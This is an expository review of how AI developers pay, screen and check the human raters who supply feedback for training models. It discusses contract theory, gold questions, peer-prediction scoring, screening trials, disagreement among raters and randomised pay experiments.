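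Two papers by Liu and colleagues analyse the general case, in which a rater can choose any level of effort. The reward for a little more effort is the bonus multiplied by the resulting rise in the chance of passing. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that this reward follows roughly a bell curve centred on the pass mark. Raters far below or far above the mark gain little from trying harder, because it barely changes their chance of passing. A rater therefore adds effort only until the extra reward no longer justifies it, which happens a little above the mark. As the number of checked items n grows, the bell curve narrows and the rater's safety margin above the mark shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n).

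This makes extra checking much less useful than you would expect from ordinary statistics. If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the mark, the chance of wrongly failing would fall exponentially as n grew. Because raters reduce their effort as the test becomes more precise, the chance falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). An earlier model by Frick, Iijima and Ishii gave an exponential rate, but it let the agent choose from only a short list of effort levels.

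### All-or-nothing bonuses and proportional pay

Liu and colleagues judge a pay scheme by the developer's shortfall, which is how much less the developer gains (the value of the ratings minus the pay) than it would if it could observe effort directly. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall is of order 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. With a linear contract, in which pay rises in line with measured quality, it is of order 1/n, and no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would cut the first shortfall by about 56% and the second by 75%. These rates are for large n, so they don't show which scheme is better when a developer checks only ten items. The second paper, on gold questions, extends the result for bonuses to a much wider class of tests.

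Both shortfalls also depend on how much information each checked item gives about effort. For the checks in the previous section, this Fisher information is c²/(1 − c²η²), where c is the check's multiplier and η is the effort the developer wants. At η = 0.9, an item with a multiplier of 0.9 gives about 24 times as much information as one with a multiplier of 0.3, so under a linear contract the developer can reach the same shortfall with about one twenty-fourth as many items. The self-consistency check has this advantage only if careful raters seldom change their minds, which is uncertain.

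The most important assumption is that raters are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain $75 to a gamble that pays $75 on average. Luck in the check makes the job less attractive to them, so the developer has to pay extra to make up for it. Without risk aversion, this problem disappears, because a rater who cares only about average pay will choose the ideal effort under a linear contract of the right steepness, even if the developer checks a single item. But it seems unrealistic to assume that raters who need the money for rent care only about average pay.

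The model also assumes that each increase in care is at least as hard as the last, that pay stays within set limits and that the developer can predict how the rater will respond. It fixes the number of items, so it leaves out the temptation in the shift example, where a careless rater earns more by rating three times as many.

Linear contracts are harder to use than their better rate suggests. In the shift example, a careful rater gets nine of ten gold questions right on average and a careless one gets seven. Care costs the rater $50, so each right answer has to be worth $25 to make up for it. A careful rater would then earn $250 a shift, or $5 an item, unless the developer deducted about $175 from everyone's pay. With the deduction, a careful rater who got only six right would take home nothing. That would happen about once in 80 shifts, but few people would accept such terms, and employment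 law might forbid them.

Liu and colleagues point out another disadvantage of linear pay in their paper on gold questions. Under linear pay, a rater's effort depends on how tiring they find the work, which the developer has to guess, whereas with a pass mark the developer knows roughly how much effort the rater will make.

### Work that no check measures

All of this assumes that effort is a single quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

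Suppose a rater must choose the better answer, which the employer checks with gold questions, and report any dangerous statements, which the employer doesn't check. If an hour of either task is equally tiring, a bonus for the checked task gives the rater a reason to spend all their time on it. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has the same reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. If the unchecked task matters enough, the employer may do better with a fixed wage, provided that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

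The argument also explains what went wrong in the shift example. The developer can count items perfectly but can measure quality only roughly, so a piece rate draws effort away from quality. The developer can respond by raising the quality bonus or lowering the piece rate, and lowering the piece rate doesn't require a better test of quality.

A check can divide the work into measured and unmeasured parts. If raters can recognise the gold questions, they can work carefully on those and rush through the rest. A bonus for self-consistency has a similar problem, because the easiest way for raters to repeat their choices is to follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer answer. Some raters already do this, and the bonus would give the others a reason to do it too.

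### Payment without known answers

Peer-based payment compares raters with each other, so it does not require known correct answers. The simplest form, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other works poorly when the correct answer is unpopular. Suppose raters mark medical answers as dangerous or safe, and 10% of the answers are dangerous. Careful raters flag 60% of the dangerous answers and mistakenly flag 5% of the safe ones. A careful rater who thinks an answer is dangerous should expect another careful rater to flag it only 36% of the time, because the other rater may miss the danger and the first may be wrong about it. Flagging the answer therefore earns the payment 36% of the time, while calling it safe earns it 64% of the time.

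Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way around this, which they called peer prediction. The system treats each mark as a forecast of what another rater will say:

1. The rater marks the answer as dangerous or safe.
2. The system works out how likely a second rater would be to flag the answer if the first mark were honest. In the example, this probability y is 36% after a flag and 7.5% after a "safe".
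3. The system scores that forecast against the second rater's actual mark. One suitable formula gives 2y − y² points if the second rater flagged the answer and 1 − y² if not.

The formula is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. A rater who has seen the danger expects 0.77 points for flagging it and 0.68 for reporting none. A rater who has seen no danger expects 0.93 for saying so and 0.85 for flagging one. Honest reports score higher in both cases, as long as the other rater is honest too, and the developer can pay enough per point to make careful reading worthwhile.

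The difficulty is that the system must know the 10%, the 60% and the 5% in advance, and the raters must believe the same figures. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced, requires the raters to share such beliefs but doesn't require the system to know them. Each rater gives a mark and also estimates what share of the others will flag the answer. The score for the mark is

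ln(actual share giving that mark / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Raters earn a second score for accurate predictions. The method thus rewards marks that turn out to be more common than people predicted, even if they are still in the minority.

In the same example with a large group, a rater who has spotted the danger expects 36% of the others to flag the answer. Raters who flag it will predict 36% and those who don't will predict 7.5%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is about 13%. Honestly flagging the answer scores ln(0.364/0.133), or about 1.01. Calling it safe scores ln(0.636/0.807), or about −0.24, because "safe" is less common than predicted.

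The truth serum can fail in small groups, which matters because AI developers often collect only a few ratings per item. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters in which a rater scores −0.45 on average for answering honestly and 0.30 for lying. The paper's version works for any group of three or more when there are only two possible ratings. It takes a second rater's prediction, moves it up or down according to the first rater's rating, and scores the result against a third rater's rating. But every rater still has to make a prediction for each item, which could take nearly as long as rating it.

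### When everyone gives the same answer

The usual objection to peer-based payment is that raters can match each other without doing the work. Although honest marks are the best response to other honest marks, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains that other arrangements can be stable too. In the example, careful and honest raters average 0.91 points under peer prediction. If everyone calls every answer safe without reading it, each gets 0.99, and anyone who flags an answer loses points. This can happen without collusion, since a tired rater may call everything safe anyway.

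The paper proposes a different scoring rule and a penalty when all raters give the same mark. This removes the most obvious shortcuts, but it would also penalize raters who all correctly judged an answer safe.

Later methods compare raters across many items. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) builds on a payment method that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. Two raters earn money for agreeing on an item they both rated and lose money to the extent that their marks on different items also agree. Careful raters in the example agree on 86.7% of shared items. Their marks on unrelated items agree 81.2% of the time because most answers are safe, so their pay is based on the difference of 5.5 percentage points. Raters who call everything safe agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing, whereas plain output agreement would have paid them more than the careful raters.

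This method works without extra forecasts or knowledge of how common dangerous answers are, but it requires items to be alike before anyone reads them and raters to use the same approach on all of them. The reward for care is also small compared with how much pay varies by chance, so risk-averse raters would need many items before the reward mattered much to them.

### Peer-based payment for AI feedback

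Preference comparisons don't fit that method directly, because comparisons among the same few answers are related. If answer A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. Chen, Feng and Yu use this relationship. Suppose a rater prefers the short answer about the baby's cough to the long one. The system brings in a third answer, which one other rater has compared with the long answer and another has compared with the short one. If the short answer is better, the third answer should beat the long one more often than it beats the short one. So the first rater gains when the third answer beat the long one and loses when it beat the short one. If the other two raters chose without reading, the gains and losses cancel on average.

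To test the idea, the researchers calculated what 249 people would have earned from their existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have had a net gain with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers chose a fairly uniform group of Japanese women, partly to limit disagreements that the model can't handle, and nobody was paid.

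The method assumes that raters have similar tastes. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging the quality of AI answers, but the evidence on psychiatrists suggests it isn't always. A psychiatrist who puts safety first, but whose pay depends on two colleagues who put engagement first, may earn more by misreporting. The model also leaves out the effort that rating takes, although Chen and colleagues think they could add a simple choice between working and not working.

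Another approach pays raters for agreeing on whole rankings. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each rater gains a point for every pair of answers that a peer put in the same order and loses a point for every pair in the opposite order. Four answers make six pairs, so identical rankings score 6, and rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring answers score 4.

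They prove that, under their assumptions, an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as a dishonest one. This guarantee is stronger than a higher average score, because it makes honesty best even for a rater who is risk-averse or only needs a minimum score to keep the job. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, had found that no earlier peer-based method naturally offered this guarantee without strong assumptions. The guarantee doesn't remove the cost of risk that Liu and colleagues describe, since a careful rater's pay still varies with luck.

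The proof assumes that each honest comparison is more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it. A paediatrician outnumbered by uninformed parents knows this is false for the answer with the honey. Paying raters for agreement would then reward the paediatrician for keeping quiet on the kind of item the developer hired an expert to judge.

Raters can also still coordinate, because those who all submit the same fixed ranking score at least as well as honest ones. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that nobody can rely on position or particular wording. This would defeat a rule such as "always pick the answer on the left", but not "always pick the longer answer" unless the rephrasing also evened out the lengths. Length takes no effort to judge and looks the same to everyone, so it predicts other raters' choices better than quality does. The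 proof doesn't cover shortcuts like this, because it assumes that what raters notice about the answers tends to follow the answers' true order.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies these ideas to AI models instead of people, scoring a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Human raters, however, may care about the result, and payment alone may not solve this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters can have ideological motives, and a rater who wants to change how a chatbot talks about politics may accept a few cents less per item to do it.

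A few gold questions can make coordination much less attractive to raters. Suppose agreement pays $0.50 an item and everyone else picks the longer answer, which is the better one 60% of the time. A careful rater earns an average of $0.30 an item, while one who copies the others earns $0.50. If one item in twenty is a gold question on which the longer answer is wrong, a $4 penalty for each miss costs the copier an average of $0.20 an item, which cancels the advantage. The penalty has to be larger still to make up for the extra time that careful reading takes.

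## Studies of whether screening picks out better raters

A screening test is worth its cost only if people who pass it later rate better than people who fail it. In the mathematical models this is true by assumption, because each rater has one accuracy for both test items and real ones. Trials with real people suggest that screening finds raters who pay attention, and that their quality on simple work lasts for months. The evidence that it finds people with better judgement is much weaker.

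### From 200 applicants to twelve raters

In the most detailed trial, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023, *A Needle in a Haystack*) looked for people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate computer-written summaries of news articles. They considered only people in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 jobs and had at least 99% of their work approved.

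Applicants first took a qualification test that paid $1. It explained six qualities of a good summary, such as correct grammar and faithfulness to the article, and asked applicants to restate the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on all six qualities, and the researchers compared these 18 yes-or-no answers with their own. The last item also contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. This attention check tests only whether someone is reading.

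Of the 200 applicants, 62 failed the attention check. Only 26 passed it and made no more than one mistake on the rest. A person who is right 90% of the time would have only a 45% chance of meeting this strict standard, and someone who is right 70% of the time would almost never meet it.

The researchers then offered those 26 an endurance task of ten sets of four summaries, which took about an hour and paid $7.50. Nineteen accepted and twelve finished. Nobody failed for rating badly, so this stage selected for willingness to keep going. One of the twelve submitted most sets in less time than it takes to read the article. The task was long enough to provide the data needed to judge raters, who had to finish eight sets, or 32 ratings, before their agreement with one another was clearly better than chance.

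The twelve raters scored from 1 to 10 how well a summary captured the article's most important points. They agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, or 0.45 without the rater who rushed. Three researchers who did the same task reached only 0.20. People can reasonably differ about which points are most important, so the higher agreement doesn't make the twelve better judges than the researchers.

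In the last stage, the real task, raters saw pairs of summaries and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. All twelve accepted, and eight finished all 30 sets within a week. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to 276 people who met only the basic entry requirements, and to eight people from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted raters. They also tried to identify the reliable raters among the 276 afterwards using MACE, a statistical method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates reliability from the ratings themselves.

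| Group | Raters | Agreement with one another (alpha) | Correlation with experts | Cost per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both stages | 8 | 0.53 | 0.33 | $27 |
| CloudResearch | 8 | 0.51 | 0.17 | $31 |
| Unscreened | 276 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Unscreened, filtered afterwards | 53 | 0.38 | 0.07 | $175 |

Screening made a large difference to agreement. The unscreened group had the same records of approved work as the screened raters, so a good marketplace record is very weak evidence that someone will rate well. Dropping those who rushed or did fewer than three sets barely changed the unscreened group's agreement. Some of the difference may come from practice, though, because the screened raters did 30 sets each and the unscreened ones about two. The trial can't separate the effect of choosing better raters from the effect of giving them more practice.

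The costs in the table leave out recruitment. The two screening stages cost $514, or about $43 for each of the twelve who passed. With the full $514 included, the eight screened raters cost about $730. Eight CloudResearch raters cost about $250, and the same number of usable raters from the filtered group would have cost $1,400. Screening from scratch was much cheaper than hiring everyone and discarding most of the work, but the researchers would have had to reuse their raters for about 16 jobs of this size to save money compared with CloudResearch.

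The column on experts is less encouraging. The researchers compared each group's median score with an expert panel's on 50 questions. They published a rank correlation of 0.03 for the screened raters, with a margin of error (−0.61 to 0.65) that rules out almost nothing. Calculating the correlations directly from the 50 sets of scores in their appendix gives the figures in the table. The screened raters' correlation of 0.33 has a margin of error of about 0.05 to 0.55, so their scores probably did follow the experts' to some extent. The differences between the three human groups could easily be chance. GPT-4, a language model that was new at the time, reached 0.84 by the same calculation.

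Some of the errors are hard to explain as differences in taste. In one question, raters saw two sentences about red panda cubs that differed only in saying "on" or "in" the Isle of Man, and rated how much of the first sentence's information the second contained. The experts gave it 5, and the screened raters' median was 2. Another question was whether a sentence about chief executives who avoid the press contained a remark that Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight. The experts gave it 1, but the screened raters and the CloudResearch raters both had a median of 5. On 11 of the 50 questions, the screened raters' median differed from the experts' by at least two points.

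These people had given at least 17 correct answers out of 18 on the qualification test, but that test asked about different things, such as grammar. No later step checked whether they were right, and the researchers suggest adding one. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a version of the two-stage design in which the test did measure accuracy at the job itself. Applicants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, marked errors in computer-written text, and the researchers invited those whose marks matched their own well enough. Of 230 applicants, 50 qualified and 45 accepted.

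### Gold questions that look like ordinary ones

A qualification test shows how someone rates when they know they are taking a test. Gold questions mixed in with the work can show how they rate the rest of the time, as long as they don't stand out. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on gold questions, suggest a cheap way to find suitable ones:

1. Take the preference comparisons that raters are about to do, and have an existing reward model estimate the probability that the first answer is better.
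2. Rank the comparisons by how far this probability is from 50%.
3. Use those at the top of the list as gold questions, with the reward model's choice as the right answer.
4. If possible, have experts look through them and remove any that are debatable.

The questions come from the same pool as the ordinary items, so they have the same format and subject matter. They also tend to have answers that people accept. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the 10% of items where its confidence was highest.

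The experts' check is important even though the procedure makes it optional. A reward model is trained on earlier raters' judgments, so its high confidence can reflect their biases. If those raters preferred long, kind answers, the model might assign high confidence to the wrong answer, such as one that recommends honey for a baby. If that item became a gold question, raters would fail it because they knew that honey can cause botulism in babies.

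To test the method, the researchers asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers to each of nine questions, most of them requests for help with something harmful or illegal. Two of the nine determined whether the rater received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these two were gold questions from the procedure above. The other 45 saw the same two questions as attention checks, with an added instruction to select a particular answer to receive the bonus.

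| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Attention checks and gold questions both separated better raters from worse ones, and gold questions appeared to do it better. But the gap between raters who passed and those who failed was only four percentage points wider for gold questions, and each rater answered only seven ordinary items, so a single mistake lowers a rater's score by 14 points. The standard error on that four-point difference would be about five points even if half the people in each group had passed, which would give the most precise comparison. The result is compatible with gold questions being much better than attention checks or no better.

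The attention checks also had a flaw that may have favoured the gold questions. The researchers chose at random which answer raters were told to select. To pass one check, as printed in the paper, raters must select an answer that explains how to make an ex-partner feel bad online. Their task is to pick the safer answer, so a conscientious rater could fail the check.

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the label already in the dataset. The researchers tried to make this a reasonable measure by using only items on which a reward model was more than 90% confident in that label. Some items are still debatable. In one, both answers explain how to shame a political opponent during a debate. And since nearly all the items were meant to be clear, the experiment shows at most that people who do well on two very clear questions also do well on seven fairly clear ones. It is unknown whether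 they are better at close comparisons.

The gold questions may also have been so easy that raters who skimmed could still get them right. The reward model gave each right answer a probability above 0.9999.

Raters learn to recognise repeated gold questions, so Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred. Even a hundred may be too few for a job that runs for months, and the developer will need to keep replacing the questions.

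### Whether early quality lasts

A test at the start soon goes out of date if a rater's quality drifts. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) examined whether quality drifts in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, using records from three large jobs on Mechanical Turk: describing parts of photographs, writing questions and answers about photographs, and checking whether other people's questions and answers were right. The largest job produced more than five million descriptions over nine months.

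Raters showed little sign of tiring, or of cutting corners once they knew what they could get away with, contrary to what the researchers expected. Among people who did at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking. A typical rater's accuracy changed by about three percentage points between start and finish. Checking also became about 25% faster.

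Early performance was therefore a good guide to later performance. For people who wrote questions and answers, the researchers used each person's average accuracy over the first five tasks to predict their accuracy over the last tenth of their work. These predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points for predicting that everyone would match the group average.

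The five tasks contained 70 questions with answers, 14 per task, and three other people checked each one. That is close to the number of items the models require for comparing a rater with the majority of others, so the finding does not support using a five-question test. It also covers only people who completed at least 200 tasks, which leaves out those who quit sooner, whether they started badly or started well and became bored.

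Stable quality could mean that people have a natural level, or that they have all settled on whatever level avoids rejection. To find out which, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,134 people, who checked whether captions matched parts of photographs. Each task had 58 captions, three of which were gold questions. Some people had to get 96% of their last 30 gold questions right to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. Within each group, some could see their score and the pass mark.

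Accuracy was almost the same in every group, between 93.3% and 95.2%, and the differences could be due to chance. But the pass mark affected who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. With a pass mark of 70%, almost everyone carried on. In this experiment, a high standard improved the pool because people who fell below it left, and it did not make those who stayed more careful.

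Models of pay predict that a rater who knows that 70% is enough will ease off until only a little above it, yet these people averaged 93.6%. This is probably because checking a caption takes a few seconds, so carelessness would have saved them very little time. Mechanical Turk also keeps a record of rejected work, which gives people a reason to stay well above 70%. Reading two long medical answers takes minutes, so raters have more reason to skim. We shouldn't assume that raters of AI answers are equally steady until someone has followed them for as long.

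Some highly accurate workers put in little effort. About 7% of the people who described images, and 2% of those who wrote questions, reused stock sentences that are true of almost any photograph, so their work was correct but nearly worthless. Hata and colleagues recommend finding good raters early and then checking them less, which is sensible as long as the remaining checks cover everything the developer wants from the work. They wrote 11,290 different gold questions for the caption experiment so that nobody could memorise them.

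### Whether agreement rewards shared taste

Most of these studies judge raters by how closely their ratings match other people's. Critics object that this selects people who share the tastes of the majority or the expert panel, which is not the same as being competent. Two recent cases show when this objection applies.

In *Auto-Features* (2026), raters linked words in car advertisements to a standard list of features. The researchers scored 44 rater accounts against a language model's answers, and two scored very low. A person then read all their submissions and found that both had plainly misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. Dropping them was clearly right, but it affected only 30 of 5,440 records. Overall agreement with the language model rose from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693, and part of that small rise was automatic, because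 the researchers replaced the 30 records with the language model's own answers.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), raters judged whether German TikTok comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded one rater who passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on this question. Low agreement alone can't show whether that rater misunderstood the question or judged the comments differently. People do differ about when a remark is hostile, and the six remaining raters split four to two on one of the researchers' own examples.

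In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out directly how often disagreement comes from taste. They took two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of AI answers, and found real disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Three of the researchers then read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and noted what might have divided the raters, allowing more than one cause per pair.

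| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. When raters split over two answers of different lengths, one rater may have wanted more detail, or may have skimmed and clicked on the longer answer. Both cases would appear in the first row. The study does show that in most disputed pairs people had something other than an error to disagree about, so treating every dissenting vote as a mistake is unjustified.

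*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether people's judgments of AI answers hold steady when the question changes form, as they should if disagreement is mainly a matter of settled taste. Each of 33 graduate students judged the same answers twice, once by scoring every answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. Across 720 pairs, two students who compared the same pair gave the same verdict 59% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. A single student's scores and choices pointed to the same verdict 60% of the time. Corrected for chance, students agreed with themselves somewhat better than with each other (a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40), but firm tastes should have produced a larger difference.

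The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format. About 10% of pairs were highly contested when students gave scores and 13% when they made choices, and the overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this to mean that few pairs are inherently ambiguous and that the format and the raters matter more. Chance also explains part of the change, because with only two raters per pair, random slips would make different pairs look contested each time. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.11. Probably a small number of pairs are really contested, and many of the others looked contested only by chance.

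Trained raters can look worse because the task has changed. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) followed six in-house raters who had been judging summaries for at least six months. When they picked the best of five summaries on a familiar screen, their average kappa was 0.59. They then moved to a new screen, where they could rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Agreement on the top choice fell to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 items. A developer who required a kappa of 0.5 would have accepted these raters on the old screen and rejected them when they first used the new one, although their competence and taste had not changed.

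Ghafouri and colleagues question whether many ratings express a preference at all. They found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same chatbot exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 57% of these cases, as with the routine greeting mentioned earlier. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot and a different one later. Wording also affected scores. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harmfulness and a rephrased version at 0. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points.

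The 44 cases were selected as the worst, and the researchers judged the cause of each one themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence about ratings in general. The researchers also accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But inconsistency appeared even among raters who had passed attention checks, so it was not confined to a few careless people. Demographic background and political and psychological traits predicted it only weakly. A developer therefore can't avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting a particular kind of person.

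This evidence supports the objection that agreement rewards shared taste on contested items. But agreement also rewards familiarity with the task, and on many items there may be no settled taste to share. None of these is a good basis for deciding which raters to keep.

### Screening on clear items and leaving the rest open

A developer can avoid most of the problem by screening only on items whose answers it could defend to a rater who got them wrong. For example, it could defend the advice about honey by pointing to the risk of botulism. Raters should not lose the job over whether they think a baby with a cough and no other worrying signs should see a doctor today, because the developer could not defend either answer to a rater who disagreed.

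How much screening achieves depends on what the raters are for. In Coyne's terms, raters who extend the developer's own judgement should match its answers, so it makes sense to drop those who often don't. For raters who supply evidence about facts, agreement with one another is also a reasonable sign of quality. But if the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, or wants a representative group to decide something on the public's behalf, Coyne argues that it should not choose people by agreement or model answers, since removing those who disagree would defeat the purpose of asking them.

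Kraus and Kroll offer a way to sort the items themselves. Their scale runs from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on a person's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. One of their examples is separating factual statements about religion from opinions. Nearly everyone will call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual and the claim that the most peaceful religions come from India an opinion, but people will disagree about a comment that expresses pity for some men and ends with "Bless them!" A developer could use the first two as gold questions and just record people's answers to the third.

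Screening raters on items with clear answers works best for factual accuracy, arithmetic and whether an answer followed its instructions. Most of these items have a defensible answer, and the only difficulty is finding someone who knows it. For instance, a pharmacist can write gold questions about doses, and a rater who fails them can't reasonably dispute the result.

When a task mixes facts with values, as most medical and legal questions do, screening works for the factual part. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about safety and engagement could all take the same test on drug interactions, but their scores would not show whose approach is better. The developer would have to decide that openly or collect all three views. Coyne recommends dividing such work into separate questions, each with its own raters and checks, which also makes it easier to see where screening can help.

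On matters of taste, such as tone and humour, raters can hardly be more or less competent, so the developer can check only their effort. One way is to ask them to explain their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that did this while collecting preferences from people with varied views. Trained auditors graded the written explanations as high, medium or low quality, and a group's work moved past the training phase only when at least 85% of its explanations were medium or better. The project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed this or other checks. A rater with an unusual preference can pass such a check by explaining it well, although the check may favour people who write fluently.

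Screening is riskiest for questions about offence, harm and politics, because even a check on effort can skew the results. This happened when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters. A developer that screens raters for these questions should compare the verdicts before and after screening, and treat a large shift as a warning.

Screening on clear items also assumes that people who do well on them are better judges of difficult items, which nobody has properly tested. The Prolific experiment didn't include difficult items. On Mechanical Turk, people who passed a demanding test on one set of questions made gross errors on another, even though the second set also had defensible answers. Gold questions should therefore resemble the real work as closely as possible and include the kinds of error that would do the most damage.

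Some developers leave out contested items. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a collection of preference comparisons for training reward models, raters worked first on pairs that looked objective and uncontroversial, and discarded any pair they couldn't decide on. That makes the ratings cleaner, but a model trained on them learns nothing about how opinions divide.

Keeping contested items is of little use, however, if the trained reward model doesn't reflect the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual vote and not just the majority's. They also found that reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, were noticeably better at telling which pairs would divide people.

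## Randomised experiments on paying raters

Researchers test how pay affects work by randomly assigning workers to different pay schemes. These experiments suggest that a bonus for accuracy improves work when the bonus is substantial and workers can do the task better by taking more care. Higher flat pay sometimes helps too. Most of the gains are modest, and nearly all the evidence comes from short online jobs such as proofreading, not from rating AI answers.

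### Higher pay for the same job

The best-known negative result comes from *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009). In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, people who were paid more did more work, but the quality was no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the habit of judging a figure against the first one you see. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else.

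The form of payment did matter. A quota, which pays only when someone has finished a set amount, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, possibly because people on a piece rate can stop as soon as the next item seems too much trouble, while a quota gives them a reason to finish. For raters, a quota might mean being paid for a completed checklist instead of for each box.

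*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that higher pay improved quality. In one experiment, people marked each of 20 pairs of images as identical or different. To prevent people from simply choosing the better-paid version of the job, the researchers first paid them $0.05 to sign up for notices of future work. They then divided 800 of these people at random into four groups of 200 and showed each group only its own version.

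| Group | Base pay | Extra pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low base | $0.50 | None | Lowest accuracy |
| High base | $1.50 | None | Better than low base (p = 0.030) |
| Unexpected bonus | $0.50 | $1 for everyone, announced after they accepted the job | Better than low base (p = 0.047) |
| Performance bonus | $0.50 | $1 for getting 80% right, announced in advance | Better than all other groups (p < 0.005) |

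Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if pay had no effect. Ho and colleagues give the group averages only in a chart, but the p-values imply rough effect sizes. The estimates here assume that everyone invited took part and that the researchers used the standard correction for six comparisons. On those assumptions, tripling the flat pay raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a worker from the 50th percentile of the low-base group to about the 60th. The performance bonus raised scores by more than half a standard deviation, enough to move the same worker past the 70th.

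Anchoring doesn't explain these results well. People in the unexpected-bonus group saw $0.50 first and then learned that they would get $1.50, so anchoring should have made them feel generously paid and work harder than people who saw $1.50 from the start. The two groups did not differ significantly.

A proofreading experiment with 1,000 people gave similar results. Each person received a base payment of $0.50 to look for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article of 500 to 700 words. People found 1.3 more mistakes on average when everyone got an extra dollar, and also when the dollar went only to those who found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half the workers earned it, so average pay was $0.97 instead of $1.50.

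### Why higher pay helped in some experiments and not others

Ho and colleagues explain the conflict with earlier studies by what workers believe about rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can refuse to pay for bad work, and a refusal also damages the worker's record. Even a flat payment is therefore partly a reward for quality, if workers think that poor work will be rejected. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

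w × P(accepted | q) + B × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where w is the base pay, B is the bonus and c(q) is the cost to the worker of producing that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose the customer raises w by a dollar. If the worker thinks that better work is more likely to be accepted, the extra dollar makes better work more attractive. If the worker is sure of being paid anyway, it adds a dollar at every level of quality and so gives no reason to try harder.

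Ho and colleagues' explanation is that higher pay did nothing in earlier experiments because the tasks were so easy that people did well even for low pay, or because the instructions had already settled what counted as acceptable. They put Mason and Watts in the second group. The explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues arrived at it afterwards and did not rerun the earlier tasks with different instructions.

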